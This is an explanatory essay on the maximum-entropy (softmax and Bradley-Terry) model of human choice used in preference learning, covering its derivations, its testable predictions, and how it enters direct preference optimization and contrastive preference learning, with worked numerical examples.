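# Maximum-entropy assumptions in preference learning, and whether human choices fit them

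## What is a maximum-entropy model of choice, and why is it used?

Preference learning trains AI systems on human comparisons. A person reads two answers to the same question, or watches two short recordings of a robot at work, and picks the one they prefer. After many thousands of picks, a training algorithm adjusts the system to produce more of what people favoured. The algorithm needs a formula relating each pick to the quality of the two options. In the formula most methods use, people pick the better option more often, and the odds of picking it grow exponentially with the difference in quality. This formula is called a maximum-entropy model of choice because statisticians class it among the maximum-entropy distributions, which spread probability as evenly as a stated constraint allows.

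The formula has to allow for randomness because people do not always make the same choice. *Stochastic Choice Theory* (Strzalecki, 2025) reports that people reverse a substantial fraction of their choices on a repeat trial, whether the trials are minutes or days apart. Among models that allow for this, machine learning and AI alignment researchers usually use the exponential one, according to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024).

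### Rewards, policies and two measures of spread

An answer's reward is a number that represents how good the answer is. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. A language model is a policy because, for any prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible answer. The reference policy is the model before preference training.

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it equals −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. With natural logarithms, a fair coin has entropy 0.69, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.33, and a coin with two heads has zero.

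The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), measures how far a distribution p is from a distribution q. It is zero when the two are the same and grows large when p puts weight on an outcome that is nearly impossible under q. The nine-in-ten coin has a divergence of 0.37 from the fair coin. If q is uniform over N options, the divergence is log N minus the entropy of p, so penalizing divergence from a uniform reference policy is equivalent to rewarding entropy.

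### The softmax choice rule

Suppose a person faces options a, b, c and so on, each with a score r. The score is whatever quantity the person judges by; for now, take it to be the reward. Under the softmax choice rule the probability of picking a is

P(a) = exp(r(a)/τ) / [exp(r(a)/τ) + exp(r(b)/τ) + exp(r(c)/τ) + …]

The labeller temperature τ sets how noisy the choices are. When τ is close to zero, the person nearly always picks the best option, and when it is very large, they pick almost at random. The same formula gives the Boltzmann distribution in statistical physics, so AI researchers call someone who chooses this way "Boltzmann-rational".

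With two options the rule reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 as a method for ranking things from paired comparisons:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(a) − r(b)]/τ))

If answer a scores one point more than answer b, the person picks a 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 62% of the time at temperature 2. At temperature 0.1, the person picks a about 99.995% of the time, and picks b only about once in 22,000 comparisons. A single pick is therefore close to proof that the chosen answer scores higher when the temperature is 0.1, but it is weak evidence when the temperature is 2, and an algorithm would need many repeated comparisons to establish which answer scores higher.

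Choices alone cannot reveal the temperature, however. Multiply every score by ten and the temperature by ten, and every probability stays the same. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, concludes that any claim about the right temperature is empty until someone fixes the scale of the rewards. (Many papers, Pitis's among them, write the rule with an inverse temperature, 1/τ, and call it β. In direct preference optimization β stands for something else again, which comes up below.)

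Researchers have justified this rule over other curves that rise from 50% towards 100% by deriving it in several ways. Three of these derivations involve definite claims about the person choosing.

### A chooser who does well enough on average

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, start from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, meaning that they settle for a good enough option instead of searching for the best. They express this as a constraint that the person's average reward falls short of the best available reward by a fixed amount, ε. Many probability distributions over choices meet this constraint. To select one, they follow the physicist Edwin Jaynes's 1957 principle of taking the distribution with the highest entropy, because any other would build in information that the modeller does not have.

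Suppose a person chooses among three answers with scores 2, 1 and 0, and their choices average 1.575. They could reach that average by picking the best answer 57.5% of the time, the middle one 42.5%, and the worst never. That pattern has entropy 0.68, but using it as the model adds the assumption that the person never picks the worst answer. The highest possible entropy for this average is 0.83, which comes from picking the three answers 66.5%, 24.5% and 9% of the time. Those are the softmax probabilities at temperature 1. In general, maximising entropy subject to a fixed average reward requires log P(a) to equal r(a)/τ plus a constant, where 1/τ is the multiplier on the constraint. Exponentiating both sides gives the softmax rule. A larger shortfall ε means a higher temperature.

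An older, related argument comes from Brian Ziebart's work on inferring rewards from demonstrations. It requires the distribution to match observed behaviour on average, and maximising entropy under that constraint again yields an exponential form.

Jeon and colleagues call satisficing and Boltzmann rationality equivalent, which seems too strong. Simon's satisficer takes any option above a threshold and might be indifferent between a good option and a superb one, whereas the softmax chooser is always more likely to pick the superb one. The derivation describes a person whose average performance is good enough, and about whom the modeller knows nothing else.

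The derivation also explains less about pairs than about longer menus. With only two answers, the average reward already fixes the probabilities, so maximizing entropy has no effect. If the gap is one point and the shortfall is 0.27, the person must pick the better answer 73% of the time. If the gap shrinks to half a point and the shortfall stays the same, the person must pick the *worse* answer 54% of the time, which is absurd. To recover the Bradley-Terry curve with one temperature for every pair, the modeller has to constrain the average over a whole batch of comparisons, which gives a single multiplier and so a single τ. This is reasonable, but it is an addition to the satisficing story.

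### A chooser whose valuations carry noise

Economists and psychologists usually derive the softmax rule differently. They define each option's utility as its score r(a) plus a random term, and assume the person picks the option with the highest total. If the random terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities follow the softmax rule exactly. The Gumbel distribution is a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail, and it describes, for instance, the largest of many random draws. With two options, a and b, the person picks a whenever b's random term minus a's is less than r(a) − r(b). The difference between two independent Gumbel terms has a logistic distribution, so the probability of picking a follows the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model. In this derivation, the temperature is the width of the noise distribution.

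The economist Daniel McFadden built this into a method for studying how people choose between cars, buses and trains, and shared the 2000 Nobel prize in economics for it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), distinguishes two interpretations of the noise. In the psychological tradition of Louis Thurstone and Duncan Luce, the person's own choice is random. For McFadden, each person chooses deterministically, and the randomness represents tastes and circumstances that the analyst cannot see. Both interpretations are relevant to preference learning, since one labeller may give inconsistent answers, and a hundred labellers may each be consistent but disagree with one another. The pooled data can look the same in both cases, but in the second, no single set of scores underlies all the labellers' choices.

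The weak spot is the assumption that errors of judgement follow a Gumbel distribution. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) notes that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason why they should. Thurstone's model used normally distributed noise, which gives a slightly different curve. If both curves are scaled to give a 73% chance of picking the better answer at a gap of one point, then at a gap of five points the logistic curve predicts that people pick the worse answer about 7 times in 1,000, and the normal curve about once in 1,000. The choice of noise hardly matters for close calls, but for lopsided pairs it changes how surprising a "wrong" pick is, and therefore how much that pick affects the scores an algorithm infers.

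### A chooser who pays for attention

Matějka and McKay explain the noise without assuming a distribution of errors. In their model, a person does not know what the options are worth, and finding out takes effort. The person decides what to look into and how closely, then takes the option that looks best. The effort equals a constant λ times the expected reduction in uncertainty, measured in entropy. This is like asking a series of yes-or-no questions that each take the same effort, since the expected number of questions is roughly proportional to the reduction in entropy.

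That cost has a second description. It equals λ times the average KL divergence between how the person chooses after looking and how the person chooses overall, before anything specific to this case comes in. The person therefore trades reward against a penalty for departing from habit, and the best trade is

P(a) = P₀(a) exp(v(a)/λ) / Σ P₀(b) exp(v(b)/λ)

where v is the true payoff and P₀(a) is the overall rate of choosing a, which depends on the person's prior beliefs and on the price of attention. If the options look alike beforehand, the P₀ terms are all equal and cancel, and what remains is the plain softmax rule with the price of attention as its temperature.

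If the options do not look alike, the labeller's habits still affect the choices. Suppose a labeller has learned that long answers tend to be better and picks the long one 80% of the time overall. When the short answer is actually one point better and λ = 1, this labeller picks it only 40% of the time. An algorithm that assumes the plain Bradley-Terry model would infer from those picks that the long answer is better. The labeller is choosing optimally given the effort of reading, so the error does not come from carelessness that better incentives would wholly remove. Higher stakes would reduce it, because doubling all the payoffs has the same effect on choices as halving the effort that attention requires.

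Of the three accounts, this one is the most convincing description of someone reading two long answers under time pressure. It also supports the plain rule least, because two answers from a language model usually look different at a glance.

### One temperature for everybody

Each derivation gives a softmax within a single choice problem, but training usually applies the same τ across problems, to easy and hard questions and to fresh and tired labellers. On the attention account, a shared τ requires the penalty per unit of information, λ, to be constant. A labeller with a fixed limit on attention would have a different effective λ from one comparison to the next. On the noise account, a shared τ requires the Gumbel noise to have the same scale in every comparison. A fixed temperature also leaves out learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) argues that Boltzmann rationality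 by itself describes only an inability to optimise, so it pairs the softmax rule with a separate assumption that the chooser's estimate of the reward improves over time.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more broadly that the softmax rule treats human error as random scatter around the right answer, whereas decades of psychology research have found systematic errors, such as anchoring on a first number or weighing losses more than gains. No value of τ can make the rule produce these systematic errors.

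Researchers still use the rule despite these objections, partly because it is convenient. Its single parameter adjusts its predictions smoothly from random to perfect choice, and they have extended it well beyond comparisons. Jeon and colleagues use it to interpret demonstrations, spoken instructions, a push on a robot's arm and the act of switching the robot off.

### What the rule commits its users to

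The softmax rule makes testable predictions. The best known is independence from irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing a and choosing b does not depend on the other options. If people choose tea twice as often as coffee, adding juice to the menu may reduce how often they choose each, but the rule predicts that they will still choose tea twice as often as coffee. IIA follows from the softmax formula because the two probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels when one is divided by the other.

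In 1959 Luce showed the converse, that IIA leads to the softmax form. Pitis gives a compact version of the argument, which assumes that the ratio of any two options' choice probabilities depends only on the difference in their scores. For three options a, b and c, the ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c must equal the ratio of a to c. The function that maps score differences to ratios must therefore turn sums into products, and if it also always favours the better option, it must be an exponential.

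The economist Gérard Debreu objected almost at once that IIA mishandles near-duplicates. Pitis illustrates the objection with a language model that has eleven equally good candidate answers, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. Under IIA, the ten paraphrases together receive 91% of the probability and the other answer receives 9%, although there are only two distinct answers. Matějka and McKay's chooser avoids this problem by ignoring an option that is known in advance to duplicate another, which violates IIA.

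Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) does not constrain a choice between two options, since there is no third option to be irrelevant. Pitis states that in the pairwise comparisons typical of preference learning, any increasing function of the score gap would satisfy IIA, so IIA does not require the exponential form. Luce's theorem therefore supports the Bradley-Terry model less than the model's users might suppose.

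For pairs, the sharp test is instead whether the log-odds add up. Luce and Patrick Suppes published this test in 1965, and *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* describes it as the characterization that covers binary choice. If people pick a over b 73% of the time and b over c 73% of the time, the odds are 2.7 to 1 in each case, so the odds of a over c must be 7.4 to 1, which is 88%. Thurstone's model, which uses normal noise, predicts 89%. An experimenter would need roughly 4,000 repetitions of the comparison between a and c to tell those two figures apart, even with the other two rates known exactly. Small differences in the shape of the curve are thus hard to detect with close pairs, and a good fit there is weak evidence for the exponential form in particular.

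Strong stochastic transitivity is a looser requirement. It says that if people pick a over b at least half the time, and b over c at least half the time, they must pick a over c at least as often as the higher of those two rates. A weaker version, moderate transitivity, requires only that the rate for a over c be at least the lower of the two. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) describes a robust class of cases in which the strong version fails and the moderate one holds. These cases count against every model in which the choice probability rises with the score gap and depends on nothing else, not just the logistic model, because all such models imply the strong version.

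Perhaps the model's most demanding assumption is that the error rate depends only on the gap in value between the two options. Two drafts of a paragraph that differ by one corrected error may be one point apart, and a poem and a proof may be one point apart too. The model gives both pairs the same error rate, but most people would find the drafts far easier to compare because they differ only in the error. He and Natenzon list Luce's model among those that leave out this effect of how much the options differ.

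### Three separate assumptions

Arguments about whether "the maximum-entropy assumption" holds often treat several claims as one, though each can be false independently of the others. One of these claims, the choice rule, is that people choose between options with probabilities given by a softmax of the options' scores, with some temperature τ. Experiments that test this claim provide evidence about human psychology and about the way labels are collected.

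Another concerns the score. The softmax rule needs a number for each option but doesn't specify where that number comes from. For a written answer, the natural candidate is the reward of the whole answer. For a stretch of a robot's behaviour, there are at least two candidates, the partial return (the sum of rewards collected along the way) and the regret (how much the stretch loses compared with acting optimally). Contrastive preference learning (CPL) assumes that people judge by regret. People could follow the softmax rule perfectly and still judge by a different quantity from the one the algorithm uses.

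The remaining assumption is about the trained system. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). The method rests on a formula for the best policy, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) writes as

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

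Here x is the prompt, y an answer, π_ref the reference policy, and Z(x) the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The policy temperature β is the weight on the KL penalty for departing from the reference policy. If there are only two possible answers, and the reference policy gives a 10% chance to the one that scores one point higher, the best policy gives that answer a 23% chance at β = 1 and a 99.96% chance at β = 0.1.

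The formula is the same as Matějka and McKay's, with the reference policy in place of habit and β in place of the attention parameter τ. But τ describes people, whereas an engineer chooses β. A policy of this form maximises reward minus a KL penalty, so it would still be optimal under that penalty even if people didn't follow the softmax rule, though the rewards in it might be wrong.

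## Where does the assumption enter direct preference optimization?

Before DPO, engineers usually trained language models on comparisons in two stages. They first fitted a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score, so that the differences between scores predicted people's picks. They then used reinforcement learning to raise the average score the reward model gave the language model's answers, while keeping the language model close to the reference policy. DPO replaces both stages with one round of supervised training on the comparisons. Its derivation uses the softmax formula twice, once for the labeller and once for the trained model, and combines both uses in a single loss function.

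### The derivation

The starting point is the objective of the reinforcement learning stage. For each prompt x, the aim is to find the policy π that maximises

E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average runs over answers y drawn from π. The KL divergence is itself an average, of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], so dividing everything by β turns the objective into the average of

r(x,y)/β − log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

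The previous section gave the best policy without proof as π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x). Its logarithm is log π_ref + r/β − log Z(x). Substituting this into the line above gives log Z(x) − log[π(y|x)/π*(y|x)], whose average is log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π*). Z(x) does not depend on π, so the best policy is the one that makes the divergence zero, which is π*. This policy is soft-optimal, meaning that it favours higher-reward answers exponentially but leaves some probability on every answer the reference policy could produce.

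This formula is hard to use directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. *Direct Preference Optimization* instead runs it backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x,y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model with τ = 1 puts the probability of picking y₁ over y₂ at σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that a language model can compute. The last step is to put the network in training, π_θ, in place of π* and to choose its parameters so that the recorded picks are as probable as possible. For a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss is

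−log σ(β log[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])

Researchers call β log[π_θ/π_ref] the implicit reward. The normalizing term cancels because the choice rule uses only differences in reward, so adding the same amount to every answer's reward changes neither the choices nor the best policy.

### One pair in numbers

Suppose the reference policy gives the chosen answer a probability of 1% and the rejected answer 4%. (Whole answers from a language model have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratios matter.) Training starts with π_θ equal to π_ref, so both implicit rewards are zero. The predicted probability of the recorded choice is therefore 50%, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693.

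Suppose that after some training the model gives each answer a probability of 2%. The log ratios are 0.693 for the chosen answer and −0.693 for the rejected one, a difference of 1.386. At β = 0.1, the default in the DPO paper, the difference in implicit reward is 0.139 and the loss is 0.626. The fourfold change in the odds between the two answers raises the predicted probability of the observed choice only from 50% to 53.5%.

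When β is small, the policy must change a lot to fit even a mild preference. If people pick the first answer 73% of the time, the reward gap is one point, and at β = 0.1 the policy's odds in favour of that answer must rise by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000. Starting odds of 1 to 4 for the chosen answer become about 5,500 to 1. At β = 0.5, which the same paper used for summaries of Reddit posts, the factor is only 7.4 and the final odds are 1.8 to 1.

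The logistic curve also sets how strongly each comparison affects training. DPO scales each update by one minus the predicted chance of the recorded pick. In this example, that weight is 0.5 at the start and 0.465 after the change. A different model of labeller noise would give different weights. The weights matter in practice. A baseline in the DPO paper that raised the picked answer's log-probability and lowered the other's without them produced summaries made up largely of the word "when".

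### Two softmaxes, two temperatures

The softmax model of labellers' choices is a claim that experiments could refute, whereas the policy's softmax is the designer's choice of target. Either could change without the other. An engineer who thought labellers' errors were normally distributed could replace σ with Thurstone's curve and keep the rest of the derivation. Choosing a different penalty would change the link between reward and policy, but the engineer could still use Bradley-Terry to model the labellers' choices.

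The two temperatures are harder to separate because the loss contains only their ratio. If the labeller's temperature is τ instead of 1, the coefficient of the log ratios becomes β/τ. DPO's users normally leave τ at 1, which means measuring reward in units of the labeller's noise, and then choose β. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of β as a judgement about how important it is to stay close to the reference policy.

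In practice, engineers often tune β by trial. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models at several values of β and scored them on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a baseline's. The first model, built on Mistral, scored 7.6 before DPO, 14.0 at β = 0.1, 16.3 at β = 0.01 and 12.4 at β = 0.005. The other, Tulu 2, did best at β = 0.02 and broke down at 0.005. Both models were trained on the same preference comparisons, so the difference in their best β reflects the models and doesn't measure label noise.

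The two softmaxes look most alike when the reference policy is uniform. The KL penalty then amounts to an entropy bonus, and the solution, proportional to exp(r/β), is the labeller's choice rule with β in place of τ. If β equals τ, the optimal policy picks each answer with the same probability as a labeller choosing among all of them would. A smaller β makes the policy favour the better answers more consistently than the labeller does.

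Liu and colleagues prove that dropping the reference policy from DPO gives the maximum-entropy form of reinforcement learning that Ziebart developed. This is rarely desirable for language, because it replaces the reference policy, which contains what the model has already learned about writing, with a uniform distribution over strings, almost all of which are gibberish. In their experiments, the version without a reference policy did not beat DPO with a well-chosen β.

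### What DPO shares with two-stage training

Two-stage training relies on the same two softmaxes as direct preference optimization. Engineers fit the reward model by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), and the reinforcement learning stage has the same KL penalty and therefore the same ideal solution π*. Evidence that people do not choose by a softmax is therefore a problem for both methods and gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Barla and colleagues point out that both methods also share the weakness of treating the fitted reward as exact, however little data it is based on.

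DPO also assumes that the reward has the form β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π that the network can represent. A separate reward model can assign scores regardless of what the language model can represent, and reinforcement learning then looks for the best policy that the language model can represent. DPO instead uses the policy itself to represent the reward. The DPO paper proves that this form covers every reward function, up to a constant for each prompt, provided the reference policy gives every answer some probability. But the proof lets π assign any probabilities to the answers, whereas a neural network with a fixed number of parameters can represent only some of these policies.

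### Does the equivalence depend on the reference policy?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods can come apart even before the limits of the network matter. They state that the methods optimise equivalent objectives if and only if, for every pair in the data,

log[π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] > −[r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)]/β

The left side is the reference policy's log-odds in favour of the preferred answer. Adding the reward gap divided by β gives the log-odds under the soft-optimal policy π*, so the condition holds when π* gives the preferred answer more probability than the rejected one. It fails when the reference policy favours the rejected answer so strongly that the KL penalty outweighs the reward. For example, if the reference favours the rejected answer by a million to one, people prefer the other 73% of the time and β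 = 0.1, the reward multiplies the preferred answer's odds by about 22,000, but π* still favours the rejected answer by 45 to 1.

The condition is real, but it does not seem to mark where the methods diverge. Yang and colleagues say in an appendix that the algebra holds whichever answer π* favours, and that two-stage training also ends up favouring the rejected answer in these cases. They argue that the methods diverge because the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap in implicit reward grows, so its optimum is at infinity. For a given pair of answers, that happens only if every recorded choice is for the same answer. If 27 out of 100 choices are for the other answer, the loss is lowest when the predicted preference for the more popular answer is 73%.

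Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, had already proved this. When the data contain the true proportion α of people who prefer y_w, DPO and two-stage training share one optimum, at which the policy's odds equal the reference policy's odds times (α/(1−α)) raised to the power 1/β. The formula holds whether or not the reference ranks the pair correctly. When the picks are unanimous, an unrestricted reward model also runs off to infinity, so comparing DPO's runaway optimum with the finite optimum for the true reward is not a like-for-like comparison. (Those unbounded gaps are the problem that motivated a method called IPO.)

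On this reading, the pairs that violate Yang and colleagues' condition are the ones that the shared target itself ranks wrongly. The share of such pairs depends heavily on how one measures the strength of preference. Yang and colleagues find that 45.5% of pairs violate the condition for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model at β = 0.1. Their reward gap divided by β averages only 0.20, which implies a gap of 0.02. With a gap that small, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people pick the better answer 50.5% of the time. Either people's choices were close to 50-50 or the rewards were on a different scale from the one the formula needs. Still, the reference policy's log-odds had a standard deviation of 47, so even gaps of a full point, which add 10 to the log-odds, would leave many violations. Chen and colleagues instead used the proportion of raters who preferred each answer in another dataset,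 and calculated that the ideal policy for one DPO-trained model, Zephyr 7B, would rank between 90% and 100% of pairs correctly, depending on β.

The Zephyr model in fact gave the preferred answer the higher probability in only 42% of pairs, or 54% after correcting for length. So most of its misrankings come from training falling short of its target, partly because the updates for a pair shrink as the model improves on it. If the reference model favors the rejected answer by 47 in log-odds, the pair starts with a weight of 0.5 at β = 0.1, but the weight has dropped to 0.009 by the time the model is about to rank the pair correctly. Yang and colleagues describe models getting stuck at this stage, with the loss lower than at the start but the rejected answer still ranked higher.

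However, a model that misranks more pairs doesn't necessarily write worse answers. A long good answer can easily have a lower probability than a short bad one, and the model may never produce either. Liu and colleagues' Mistral model ranked 60.5% of pairs correctly at β = 0.01 and 70.4% at β = 0.005, but its answers were worse at β = 0.005.

Yang and colleagues' remedy, constrained preference optimization (CPO), adds a bonus to the objective for giving preferred answers higher log-odds. In the loss this becomes a margin, γ[1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x)], which the gap in implicit reward must exceed. Setting γ = 0 recovers DPO. Long answers have tiny probabilities, so the margin as written would be astronomically large for them, and the formula needs some rescaling to be usable. On AlpacaEval 2 with a correction for length, CPO scored 26.6% and DPO 25.1%. When the researchers deliberately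 worsened the reference policy by first training it on rejected answers from a fifth of the data, CPO scored 27.6% and DPO 17.2%. This is good evidence that a bad reference policy harms DPO. But CPO gets its advantage because it optimizes for a different policy from π*, so it changes the designer's softmax and does not restore an equivalence that DPO had lost.

### When the network cannot represent the policy

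The two methods differ when policies are restricted to those the network can represent. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) starts from the fact that a language model has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and answer. Its implicit rewards therefore make up only a small subset of all possible reward functions. If the true reward lies outside that subset, DPO suffers from misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed model and the process that produced the data, even when labellers follow Bradley-Terry perfectly and the data are unlimited. Training then settles on the implicit reward whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the true ones in KL divergence, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data.

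Their counterexample has three answers, A, B and C, with rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, so each answer has probability 1/3. Raising θ makes A more likely and B less likely, and lowering it does the reverse.

Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. People prefer A 73% of the time, and this policy can fit that only by raising θ, which lowers the probability of B, the best answer. At β = 1 the gap in implicit reward between A and C is exactly θ, so training drives θ to about 1. The probabilities become 67% for A, 9% for B and 24% for C, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.85. A reward model that can score each answer separately would learn from the few remaining comparisons that B is best. Reinforcement learning would then set θ to about −1, giving probabilities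 of 9% for A, 66% for B and 25% for C, and an average reward of 2.42.

Gopalan and colleagues prove the reversal for large β, where the policy stays close to the reference, but the arithmetic above shows that it can also occur without a large β. It doesn't require an extreme imbalance either, since DPO moves θ the wrong way once comparisons of A with C outnumber each of the other two kinds by about 3.6 to 1. If most comparisons are between A and B, DPO moves θ the right way. The direction depends on the mix of pairs in the data, and collecting more data in the same mix will not correct it.

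AuxDPO corrects this by adding an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each answer in the training data, and penalises any pattern in these numbers that would alter the two-stage solution. In the example, a small change in θ shifts probability only between A and B, so only the difference between their rewards affects the best θ. The extra numbers can therefore raise A and B together relative to C without penalty. If they raise both by 1.5, the policy only needs to contribute −0.5 to A and +0.5 to B, which gives rewards of 1, 2 and 0. All three gaps are now correct, and θ has the right sign.

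AuxDPO was tested on Llama 3.1 8B with MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice exam questions. The model answered 25.4% correctly before preference training. After training on a general preference dataset, it reached 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. After training on comparisons drawn from the exam itself, it reached 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. These gains are substantial, but they do not establish that misspecification held DPO back. AuxDPO's adjustable number for every answer also lets training absorb mislabelled pairs, which would help even if misspecification were not the problem.

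Whether two-stage training or DPO performs better depends on the limits of both the policy and the reward model. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares the methods with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. If both networks can represent what they need to, the methods perform equally well. If only the policy is too limited, two-stage training does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better, and collecting fresh comparisons during training does not always close the gap. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO has the advantage. If both are too limited, either method can do better.

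Small experiments with GPT-2 Large were consistent with this. Two-stage training performed better when the researchers froze half of the policy's layers and used a perfect reward model. An online version of DPO performed better when they left the policy unrestricted and trained only the last part of the reward model.

Shi and colleagues also give a reason to expect a policy to be weaker than a reward model of the same size. A reward model only has to score a finished answer, but a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To express the same reward, its probabilities for each token must reflect how good the likely continuations are, which depends on the reference policy as well as the reward. A reward that depends on a few simple features can therefore require a complicated policy, which takes more data to learn. In their tests with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons,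 a reward model recovered the preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did, most clearly when data were scarce.

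## Where does the assumption enter contrastive preference learning?

DPO compares whole answers to the same prompt. A robot acts step by step, and the people who judge it usually watch short clips, which may begin in different situations and stop before the task ends. Contrastive preference learning (CPL) extends DPO's idea to such clips. It applies the softmax choice rule to regret instead of reward, and it assumes that the best policy is soft-optimal, which removes the need for a separate reward model. However, the regret in CPL's formula differs slightly from the regret that researchers tested on people.

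### Partial return and regret

At each step, the robot is in a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r(s,a). A clip, or segment, is a series of consecutive steps, and its partial return is the sum of their rewards. Most earlier work on learning from clips applied the Bradley-Terry model to partial returns.

Regret needs two more quantities. The value V*(s) is the total reward that an optimal policy can expect from state s onwards. Q*(s,a) is the expected total for taking action a first and acting optimally afterwards. The optimal advantage is the difference between them:

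A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s)

The best action in any state has an advantage of zero, and every worse action has a negative one. The regret of a segment is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed. If the environment involves no chance, the values of the states in the middle cancel, which leaves

regret = V*(first state) − [partial return + V*(last state)]

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference between partial return and regret with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall and the clip stops just before the crash. In the other, a car that was about to crash swerves and is only scraped. Suppose a crash is worth −100 points and a scrape −5. The first car's partial return is 0 because it has lost nothing yet, but its regret is 100 because it has gone from a state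 worth 0 to one worth −100. The second car's partial return is −5, but its regret is 0 because a scrape was the best possible outcome from where it started. With a labeller temperature of 1, the partial-return model predicts that 99.3% of the time, people prefer the clip that stops just before the crash.

The two scores agree when the task involves no randomness and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task. DPO's comparisons meet these conditions, so its users never have to choose between the two scores.

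Regret and partial return also differ when outcomes depend on chance. Because Q* is an expected total, regret ignores luck, so someone who buys a bad lottery ticket and wins still has positive regret. Knox and colleagues accept that people can also judge by outcomes. Their model also assumes that labellers recognise optimal behaviour when they see it, which is less likely when the labellers are not experts. Even so, regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did in their own human study.

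### From regret to a loss function

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, start from the softmax choice rule with summed advantages as the score:

P(first segment over second) = σ(Σ₁ A*(s,a) − Σ₂ A*(s,a))

Here Σ₁ and Σ₂ run over the steps of the two segments, and σ is the logistic function. (The general formula lets later steps count for less, but the experiments weight all steps equally.)

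The next step replaces the advantages with something a policy network can compute. Hejna and colleagues define the best policy as the one that maximises the expected sum of r(s,a) − α log π(a|s). The average of −log π is the entropy, so this objective is reward plus an entropy bonus weighted by the policy temperature α. Within a single state the problem has the same form as DPO's, with a uniform reference policy and Q*(s,a) in place of the reward. The solution is therefore

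π*(a|s) = exp(Q*(s,a)/α) / Z(s)

where Q* and V* now count future entropy bonuses as well as rewards. The best achievable value in the state is V*(s) = α log Z(s). Substituting this for Z(s) gives π*(a|s) = exp([Q*(s,a) − V*(s)]/α), and taking logarithms gives

A*(s,a) = α log π*(a|s)

Putting the network in training, π_θ, in place of π* turns the choice rule into a loss for each recorded pick:

−log σ(α Σ₊ log π_θ(a|s) − α Σ₋ log π_θ(a|s))

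where Σ₊ runs over the preferred segment and Σ₋ over the rejected one. Training needs no reward model and no reinforcement learning.

Regret is mathematically convenient as well as psychologically plausible. In DPO, the unknown Z(x) cancels because both answers respond to the same prompt. Two clips of a robot may pass through different states, so a preference model based on partial returns would still contain the unknown values of each clip's first and last states. A model based on regret doesn't contain them, because the definition of regret already subtracts those values.

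DPO is the special case of contrastive preference learning in which each segment is a single step from a shared starting state. The advantage is then r(s,a) − V*(s), and V*(s) cancels, which leaves the Bradley-Terry model on rewards. If a KL penalty replaces the entropy bonus, log π_θ becomes log(π_θ/π_ref), and the result is the DPO loss.

Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL recovers the soft-optimal policy from unlimited comparisons if people follow the assumed choice rule. They also prove that CPL learns a policy that is optimal for some reward function, however little data it has. This second guarantee does not rule out a bad policy, because any policy that gives every action some probability is soft-optimal for the reward α log π.

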